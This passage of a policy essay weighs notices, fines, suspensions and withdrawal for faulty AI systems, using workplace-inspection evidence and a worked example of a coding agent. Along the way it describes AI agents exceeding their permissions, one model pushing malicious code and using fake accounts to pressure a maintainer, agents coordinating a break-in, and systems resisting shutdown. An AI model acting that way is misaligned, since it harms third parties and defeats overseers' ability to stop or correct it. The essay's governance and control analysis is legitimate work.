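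In workplace law, an inspector can serve one notice on whoever controls a dangerous activity and another on whoever has to fix its cause. The same approach could work for AI systems. Suppose the wholesaler bought its payment agent from a small software vendor, which built it on a large provider's model. The wholesaler should get the order to stop, because it can immediately cut off the agent's access to the bank account. The vendor should get the order to remove the stored password. If the model searches for passwords in every product built on it, the provider also needs to fix the model.

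The law often doesn't let a regulator reach all three. According to CSIS, the frontier laws in California and New York bind only the developers of the largest models, and Illinois adds outside evaluators. The vendor has no duties under any of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a system's abilities and risks come increasingly from the software and computing power around the model. They would therefore apply frontier rules to firms above a certain level of spending, whatever the properties of their models. This resembles HSE's practice of weighing a firm's whole record, and it would stop a developer from starting with a clean record for each new model, but it would still miss the small vendor.

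Economists disagree about what happens if a regulator puts the duty only on downstream firms. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer et al., 2025) models one provider and one firm that adapts the provider's AI system. In this model, a weak safety rule for the second firm alone made the final product less safe than no rule. The likely reason is that the provider leaves the safety work to its customer, which then does only what the rule requires.

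*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) adds several competing customers that bargain with the provider over its fees, and the backfiring effect disappears. In its example, travel agencies use a chatbot that sometimes gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Competition pushes the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may spend too little because it doesn't receive the full benefit of a safer model. A minimum safety level raises investment by both, though a strict one lowers profits and could drive the provider out of the market.

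Both results come from mathematical models, not observed firms, and Tsoy assumes that enforcement always works. But they agree on the provider's incentives, which is a good reason not to fine only the firm whose name is on the product.

### Who would play the workers' part?

OSHA's press releases improved safety at other firms only where unions were strong, which suggests that managers feared their workers' reaction. It isn't clear whose reaction an AI developer would fear in the same way.

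An AI developer's customers can switch suppliers fairly easily, but the people harmed may be strangers to them. Anthropic disclosed its first three break-ins on 30 July 2026, and UK AISI published its report on Mythos 5 on 4 August. Anthropic's revenue still grew 47% that quarter, compared with 144% the quarter before. Many things affect sales, so this is weak evidence that the news drove away few customers, if any.

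Investors have less power over Anthropic than their investment would usually give them. Under the company's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its public share offering, a single founders' share carries 50.1% of the general vote, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. Outside shareholders can sell, which would hurt the founders, but they can't outvote them. The trust might act on a safety scandal, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust.

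An AI developer's staff are the closest match to the unionised workers. They know where the faults are, and the developer would struggle to replace many of them at once. Anthropic's staff hold a class of shares that votes only on limited matters. Most of the laws that CSIS compared protect employees who report dangers, but New York removed that protection from the RAISE Act before it became law. The larger difference is that an engineer at an AI company worries about other people's safety, whereas a factory worker who reads about missing guardrails fears for their own.

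No study has measured whether naming an AI developer changes the behaviour of other developers. The safest assumption is that the effect found in American workplaces does not carry over. Publishing the details of a fault is still worthwhile, because another developer may have the same one.

### Sanctions in a race

Sanctions can put frontier developers at a greater competitive disadvantage than most firms in the workplace studies, because frontier developers are trying to be first to build something. Delaying one developer's model by two months may let a rival take the lead, whereas a bakery gains very little when a regulator makes the bakery next door repair its mixers.

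According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI can improve itself, and that it won't slow development alone. A company that believes this will fight an order that applies only to itself much harder than one that also binds its rivals.

Theory gives that worry some support. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews several models of such races. In one, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting the same resources among more developers shifts them towards speed. In another, by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms face a shared risk of disaster. They race for ever when the risk is low but not when it is high, and slowing down together is harder if each can hide what its AI can do. Inspection could therefore help in a way that it doesn't in factories, though nobody has tested this outside theoretical models. If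 each developer trusts the regulator to notice a rival's secret advance, it has less reason to rush.

Developers also use the race as an argument against oversight in general. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the belief that safety rules slow companies too much to compete, and quotes Google's complaint that policymakers have "paid disproportionate attention to the risks". The workplace evidence offers little support for that belief, since inspected firms in California didn't lose sales. But those firms were not in a race, and most repairs took no product off the market. The finding therefore applies less well to a long suspension of one developer, and probably holds for a repair order that covers all developers.

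### Rare disasters and frequent injuries

A sceptic could accept these findings and still consider them irrelevant to AI developers. They concern cuts, falls and crushed fingers, which happen every day, while the harms that people fear most from frontier models may not happen for years and then affect a great many people at once. Reducing small accidents also doesn't guarantee fewer large ones. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in March 2005, and a panel led by James Baker later concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign that its refineries were safe from such accidents.

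The estimate that workplace inspections reduce injuries by 4% to 10% doesn't measure the chance of a catastrophe, and regulators shouldn't cite it as if it did. A fine also can't deter a disaster in the way Becker described, because the damage could exceed everything the developer owns. This is true even of Anthropic, which had $146.6 billion in cash and other available funds in September, more than almost any company.

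Regulators can act on the events that come before a disaster, which are not rare. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst of the July runs, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting it. No real harm followed, but the same behaviour with a different target could have been very serious. Nine bad runs in 43 are enough to measure the problem, fix it and test again. A prohibition notice likewise lets a regulator act before harm occurs.

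Another reason the workplace findings may apply to AI catastrophes is that they concern how organisations react to authority, and AI developers are organisations too. The studies found that some firms fix only the fault an inspector names, that prosecution can encourage firms to hide problems, and that a visit with a penalty seems to have more effect than one without. None of these findings depends on the injury being small. Some of the evidence is thin, but that is true whatever the scale of the harm.

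Counting precursors to a disaster has limits. Even a model that passes 3,000 test runs without a breach could fail about once in every 1,000 runs. Nobody has shown that reducing small breaches makes an AI disaster less likely, and BP's experience at its refineries is a reason not to assume it does. The regulator therefore has to count the right precursors, such as attempts to enter outside systems, and not just errors that are easy to count. A model that hid its conduct well would also leave few precursors, so the method would work worst on the most dangerous model.

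## Choosing between a notice, a fine, a suspension and withdrawal

A regulator that finds a fault in a deployed AI system can choose its response by asking five questions in order. The first is how dangerous the fault is, because a firm's honesty and past record don't protect someone its system is about to hurt.

| Question | Response if the answer is yes | Support for that response |
|---|---|---|
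| Is serious harm likely before the firm can repair the fault? | Stop the dangerous part at once | Legal precedent |
| Can the firm repair the fault? | Order the repair, with a deadline and a test of completion | Measured evidence for the order, precedent for the test |
| Did the firm gain from the breach, hide it, delay or repeat it? | Add a fine | Some measured evidence that fines help, judgement about the amount |
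| Did a capable firm come forward and offer to do more than the law requires? | Accept an undertaking instead of a fine | Mostly judgement |
| Does a serious fault have no repair, or have repairs kept failing? | Withdraw the system | Precedent and judgement |

The responses can combine. A regulator might halt one function, order a repair and propose a fine on the same day.

### How firm each step is

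Whether to stop a system depends partly on how long the repair will take. A fault that will probably injure someone within three months is an emergency if the repair takes six months, but not if it takes a week.

Researchers haven't measured whether closing a workplace makes the firm safer afterwards, so the support for stopping an activity comes from other regulators' practice. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the American aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, days after the plane's second crash and before anyone had established the cause. It was the last major aviation regulator in the world to do so.

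The stop should also be as narrow as the danger allows. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blew out in 2010, the US Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then issued a similar order. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

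Repair orders have the best evidence behind them, although the American inspection studies can't separate the effect of the order from that of the fine that usually came with it. The 2013 grounding of the Boeing 787 over battery faults offers a model for deciding when a repair is complete. The regulator let each plane fly again once its operator had modified the battery by an approved method, without setting a date for the fleet's return or waiting for the accident investigation to finish.

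A repair order can cost much less to carry out when the fix is a software update. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars over a driver-assistance feature by sending them an update, and every car stayed on the road.

A fine should remove the firm's gain, and it should be larger for hiding a fault than for having one. Setting the amount still takes judgement. The House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Congress has not passed, would allow fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. It lists factors for setting the amount, such as culpability, earlier violations and whether the firm reported the problem voluntarily.

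Even a fine of $20 million a day might not be enough to make a company obey an order. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $185 million a day, or roughly $28 million in profit at its 15% margin. If an order stopped all of the company's sales, paying the fine would cost less than obeying. The bill also lets the Attorney General go to court, and a judge's order would probably matter more than the fine.

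The case for undertakings is weaker, because their good record in Australia came from a few firms that the regulator had picked. An undertaking makes most sense when the firm reported the fault itself and has the money and staff to fix it. The regulator should keep the option of fining the firm if it breaks its promise.

Almost no evidence supports withdrawal beyond a few cases like Cruise's. The regulator should use it late, and only for a fault too serious to tolerate.

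### Ways to stop part of a system

An order to stop can be partial. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early think tank proposal, sorts the options into limits on users, volume, abilities or uses, and shutdown. The table lists options roughly from mild to severe, drawing on that proposal and on the House bill, which adds a return to an earlier version.

| Restriction | When it suits | Main weakness |
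|---|---|---|
| Block named accounts | A few people misuse the system | They can open new accounts |
| Limit how much each user can do | Harm grows with volume, as in automated fraud | A single harmful action still gets through |
| Filter requests and answers | Dangerous requests are easy to recognise | The filter blocks some harmless work |
| Remove a tool, or make a person approve certain actions | An agent exceeds its permissions | The agent becomes slower and less useful |
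| Ban high-stakes uses | Mistakes matter mainly in places such as hospitals | The provider must know what its customers do |
| Return to an earlier version | An update introduced the fault | The old version may have faults of its own |
| Allow approved users only | Some people need a dangerous ability for defence | Attackers may take over an approved account |
| Suspend the whole system | The danger could arise in any use | Every customer loses it |
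| Withdraw it, with an independent review before any return | Nobody has a repair | The firm may stop looking for one |

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the choice with two invented incidents. In one, a company raises its hourly limit on requests, and criminals begin using groups of agents to steal chip designs. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers such as emergency services. In the other, attackers use a leaked rival model to break through a company's filters and obtain instructions for making a biological weapon. The company considers keeping access open for approved customers, but shuts everyone out because the attackers could break into those accounts too.

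Filters allow finer control than suspending a model. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four groups. Its classifiers aim to block all help with writing malware but allow help with taking it apart, which defenders do every day. They also block some harmless requests as a safety margin, which Anthropic can widen or narrow. A regulator worried about a bypass could order the provider to widen the margin for a month, which would inconvenience some programmers but leave the model running.

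*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes restricting the most capable models to approved users from the start. People with a legitimate need would use the model through its provider's servers, with identity checks and logs, and the provider could end their access. If the provider won't obey a regulator's order, the regulator may have to act through other companies. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Act lets authorities, in some circumstances, ask other companies to restrict the interfaces through which customers reach a system.

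Agents are harder to stop than chatbots because different companies may run different parts of them. Perez identifies six places to intervene: the model, the agent's connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips, and the power supply. If the deployer cuts off one tool, the agent may find another. If the provider stops the model, instructions it has already given may still take effect. No law that Perez surveyed provides for stopping an agent at several of these places at once. Stopping an agent also doesn't recall emails or payments it has already sent.

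Regulators should also consider what state an order leaves the system in. In July 2013, firefighters in Quebec put out a fire on a parked oil train and, as railway instructions directed, shut down the locomotive that had been supplying its air brakes. The train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic and killed 47 people. Halting an AI agent halfway through moving a company's records could leave them incomplete in both the old and new locations, so the order should require the firm to finish or reverse jobs in progress.

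All of this assumes that somebody built the controls before the emergency. Perez had two language models code about 1,400 reported AI incidents and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 left after screening. Where a stop was possible but nobody made one, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means, while informational and economic harms mostly lacked a legal or institutional means. Reported incidents are a skewed sample, but the finding about agents is a good reason to make providers build and test these restrictions before release.

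### A coding agent with 40,000 customers

Suppose, using invented figures, that 40,000 firms each give a provider's coding agent 50 tasks a day, or two million tasks in total. The agent exceeds its permissions in one task out of 5,000, usually by reading a file outside the project it is working on. Of these 400 daily breaches, one in a hundred causes damage, at an average cost of £2,000, so customers lose £8,000 a day in total. The agent saves each firm £100 a day, or £4 million altogether.

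The provider could restrict the agent in two ways. Requiring a person to approve every action outside the project would prevent 90% of the damage and reduce the agent's value to customers by 5%. Cutting the agent off from the live systems that customers' businesses run on would prevent 99% of the damage and reduce its value by 20%.

| Response during the repair | Value customers lose per day | Damage left per day, minor fault | Damage left per day, severe fault |
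|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the agent running | £0 | £8,000 | £8 million |
| Require approval outside the project | £200,000 | £800 | £800,000 |
| Cut access to live systems | £800,000 | £80 | £80,000 |
| Suspend the agent | £4 million | £0 | £0 |

For the minor fault, even the mildest restriction costs customers 25 times as much as the damage. The regulator should let the agent keep running, order a repair within 21 days, and require the provider to warn its customers and pay for any damage. The damage over those three weeks would come to £168,000, compared with £84 million for a suspension of the same length.

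The order also needs a test for whether the provider has complied. Suppose the regulator wants the breach rate below one in 50,000. A system at exactly that rate would commit about 40 breaches in a day's two million tasks. If one day's logs show fewer than 30, the rate is very probably below the target, because a system at the target would have so few breaches less than 5% of the time. A provider that had cut the rate to one in 100,000 would pass about 98% of the time.

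A provider's count of breaches leaves out any that its software fails to flag in the logs. An outside examiner can check that software by planting 200 fake breaches and counting how many it flags. If it flags 180, it probably misses a tenth of the real ones too, so the regulator should raise the provider's count by a ninth.

Suppose the harm is severe, and each damaging breach deletes live records and costs £2 million. The damage rises to £8 million a day, twice the agent's daily value to its customers, and the regulator should act the same day. Cutting the agent's access to live systems is the cheapest option, at £880,000 a day in damage and lost value combined. Suspending the whole agent would cost over four times as much.

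The difference between the two restrictions is small, though, and the regulator would be guessing most of these numbers on the first day. The calculation also leaves out risk to life. If the agent could interfere with hospital equipment, and the provider couldn't reliably separate that equipment from everything else, a full suspension would be justified however much money customers lost.

**Concealment.** Suppose the provider's engineers had found the minor fault six months earlier and the company told nobody. The fault would have caused £1.44 million in damage over those 180 days, which the provider should repay. The provider would also have made £3 million in profit from customers who would otherwise have left. If the regulator discovers about one such secret in four, then under Becker's formula the fine should be above £12 million.

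Suspending the agent as a punishment would be a mistake, because it would cost the provider's customers £4 million a day for something the provider did. Because of the concealment, the regulator can no longer rely on the provider's logs, so an outside examiner should run the completion test to check the repair. If the provider refuses access, the regulator can't tell a minor fault from a severe one, and a suspension becomes reasonable. The regulator should not accept an undertaking.

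Suppose instead that the provider passes the test, but an update three months later brings back the old breach rate. The regulator should compare rates rather than totals, because a provider that doubled its customers would have twice as many breaches even if its agent were no worse.

The cheapest response is to return to the version that passed. The regulator should also fine the provider and require it to run the completion test on a small share of customers before each new release. If the provider keeps failing, the fines should keep rising, but £8,000 of damage a day still does not justify withdrawing the agent. For the severe fault, a second failed repair might be enough to justify withdrawal, though there is no evidence that two is the right number.

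Finally, suppose the provider had published the model's weights and the 40,000 firms ran their own copies. The provider releases a corrected version within a week, and 30% of firms install it in the first month. Breaches fall only from 400 a day to about 290. The severe fault would still cause roughly £5.8 million of damage a day, and the provider could not impose any of the restrictions listed earlier.

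O'Brien and colleagues concede that their restrictions are largely unenforceable for open models. Notices to the websites that host the files would be one alternative, but Perez found no law in the survey that covers them.

### What an order should contain

Perez proposes that an emergency order should state its reasons, the conditions for return, and who decides whether the firm has met them, and that it should expire after a short period unless the regulator shows again that it is needed. In the severe version of the example, a one-page order could describe the four deletions with their dates, bar the agent from live systems until a day's logs show fewer than 30 breaches, and expire after 14 days.

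When an order expires automatically, the regulator has to justify extending it, which suits an order based on early evidence. In American environmental law, an emergency order can last up to 60 days. That seems long for a product whose provider may replace it within two months.

The firm also needs a fast appeal to somebody other than the official who issued the order. Under the House of Representatives bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security issues the order, and the firm has 48 hours to ask the same Secretary to reconsider. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The firm can then go to a federal appeals court, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to decide. Perez points out that the bill also sets no time limit on the order and no conditions for the system's return.

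A better arrangement might be a hearing before an independent tribunal within a week, with the order in force until then. A week may be too short for a tribunal to judge technical evidence, but the tribunal could at least check whether the regulator considered a narrower restriction.

Customers need warning and a fallback. The House bill would make the firm tell its users about an order and how it might affect them. O'Brien and colleagues want providers to identify safety-critical customers in advance and agree on a substitute, such as a weaker model or a human operator. They also want customer contracts to allow restrictions, so that a provider can act without fear of being sued for breach of contract. According to TechTarget, some buyers are already asking AI vendors to include something like a kill switch in their contracts.

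Withdrawing an AI system soon after its release can limit disruption. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days in 2022. O'Brien and colleagues note that neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it.

The regulator should publish the order on the day it takes effect, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. Other developers can then check for the same fault, and the public can see whether the regulator treats similar firms alike. If the regulator later lifts the order, it should also publish the evidence for that decision.

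### Political misuse and capture

Any regulator that can switch off a company's main product can use that power to punish the company for something else. Many people suspected this when the US government cut off access to Claude in June, and the suspicion could not be confirmed or ruled out because the letter was private and the evidence was missing. The House bill would give the power to a cabinet secretary, who answers to the president. It would require a report to Congress after each order, but it would exempt the information firms submit from public disclosure.

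An order is harder to misuse if it must come with written reasons, an expiry date and a right of appeal. A government could still invent a technical excuse for one, so an independent body should test both the model and its rivals for the alleged fault. If the rivals have the same fault and only one company gets an order, the regulator has to explain why.

Capture is the opposite failure, in which a regulator grows too close to the firms it oversees and does too little. The risk is high in frontier AI because the industry is so small. Appeals don't help, because a provider won't appeal if the regulator never issues an order.

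A law could instead let customers, injured people and the provider's own staff ask for a written explanation when the regulator declines to act, though the regulator would get some pointless requests. Comparing countries on what their authorities actually do would also help. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses separately whether a country has arrangements for suspending AI systems and whether an authority has restricted, suspended or withdrawn one since 2024.

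Fixed rules would reduce both problems, but they would be easy to get wrong. A rule that suspended any agent with more than 300 breaches a day would have suspended the coding agent, although its breaches caused only £8,000 of damage.

### Too slow for AI

If the degree of danger determines the first sanction, an official can restrict an AI system on the first day and keep slower measures for problems that develop more slowly. Critics of graduated sanctions could fairly object to a scheme that always started with the mildest sanction, because an AI system can cause harm in an afternoon, while a regulator that begins with a letter may need months to reach an effective order.

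Still, the regulator will often be too late, because even an official who acts within hours has to hear about the problem first. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate, and 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face's own staff and software stopped it without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its agents four days later, according to Perez.

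Providers therefore need to commit to stopping their own systems at set thresholds, and the regulator can review the decision afterwards. Some of these stops can be automatic. In the example, an agent that deleted live records at two customers in one day could lose access to live systems until a person had looked at the cases. False alarms would be a nuisance, but an unnecessary hour without access would harm customers far less than a severe breach.

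Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, comes close to this. After a serious incident, the developer and the provider must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can also order them to do so. Under the American bill, intervention comes later, because the Secretary can order a stop only after a listed incident, such as an AI system causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage, or sabotaging an instruction to shut down. Incidents during structured testing don't count, so whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face break-in depends on whether the exclusion still applies after the agents have escaped from the test.

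If a system resists being stopped, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends cutting off the infrastructure it needs to survive and operate. Perez adds that the stop mechanism should work independently of the agent, so that the agent cannot decide whether a command applies to it. The mechanism also has to verify who is giving the command, or an attacker could use it to shut down a rival's system. Some researchers propose chips that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renews their permission, but whoever controlled the renewals would have enormous power over the industry.

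### Licensing or liability instead

Another objection is that sanctions come too late by design, and that a regulator should approve the most capable models before release. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made an early case for this in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that models spread quickly. They suggested either giving a supervisor the power to punish firms that break safety standards, or requiring a licence to release a frontier model and perhaps to develop one.

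A licence makes the firm show that its system is safe, and the regulator can stop an unsafe system by suspending the licence, as California does with driverless cars. Licensing also deals with firms that are too small to pay for the harm they might cause. But it depends heavily on tests. A licensing test of 1,000 tasks would have missed the coding agent's fault about four times in five, and many faults will be rarer than that one. The regulator would have needed roughly 15,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one breach.

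Some risks appear only after release, when users find new ways to extend a model or the provider updates it. The Boeing 737 MAX had passed certification before it crashed. So a licensing regulator would still have to choose between a notice, a fine, a suspension and withdrawal whenever a licensed system went wrong.

Licensing also has political and practical obstacles. President Trump's June 2026 executive order on frontier AI says that its section on model testing does not authorise mandatory licensing. The European Commission's few dozen AI safety staff would struggle to approve every update from every developer, and a queue for licences would help companies that already had them.

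The argument for licensing is much stronger for open-weight models, because the regulator can do so little after release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would ban open release of the most capable models and set a limit above which nobody should build a system. Banning open release would also prevent researchers and defenders from inspecting or adapting these models, and it would work only if developers in other countries followed the same rule. A compromise would be to require a licence only for open release of models above a set level of dangerous ability.

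Liability takes the choice of sanction away from the regulator. If the people an AI system harms can sue, the provider has a reason to prevent harm without an inspector telling it to, and there is no agency for the industry to capture. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) includes among its principles for AI law that responsibility should fall on whoever can avoid a harm most cheaply. For the coding agent, that is the provider, since one repair protects 40,000 customers.

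Lawsuits would do little about the minor fault, though, because few firms would go to court over £2,000. They might work well for the severe one, where each victim has lost £2 million, but the victim would still have to prove what went wrong inside a system it can't examine. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) describes a proposed EU liability law that would have helped by making firms disclose evidence and letting courts presume some facts in the victim's favour, but the EU withdrew the proposal. A case can also take years, and the victim can't recover more than the company owns.

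Some supporters of lighter regulation reject liability too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against using lawsuits to make frontier developers pay for the harm their products do to others, although it accepts that any sound system must make them bear some of those costs.

Liability is probably most useful for compensating victims while the regulator deals with the fault. A published order would help victims by documenting what the system did and when. But a provider has a reason not to send an incident report if it expects customers to use the report against it in court. The law could keep the report out of court and still let victims demand the logs behind it. Some providers would then keep fewer logs, so the regulator would have to require logging as well.
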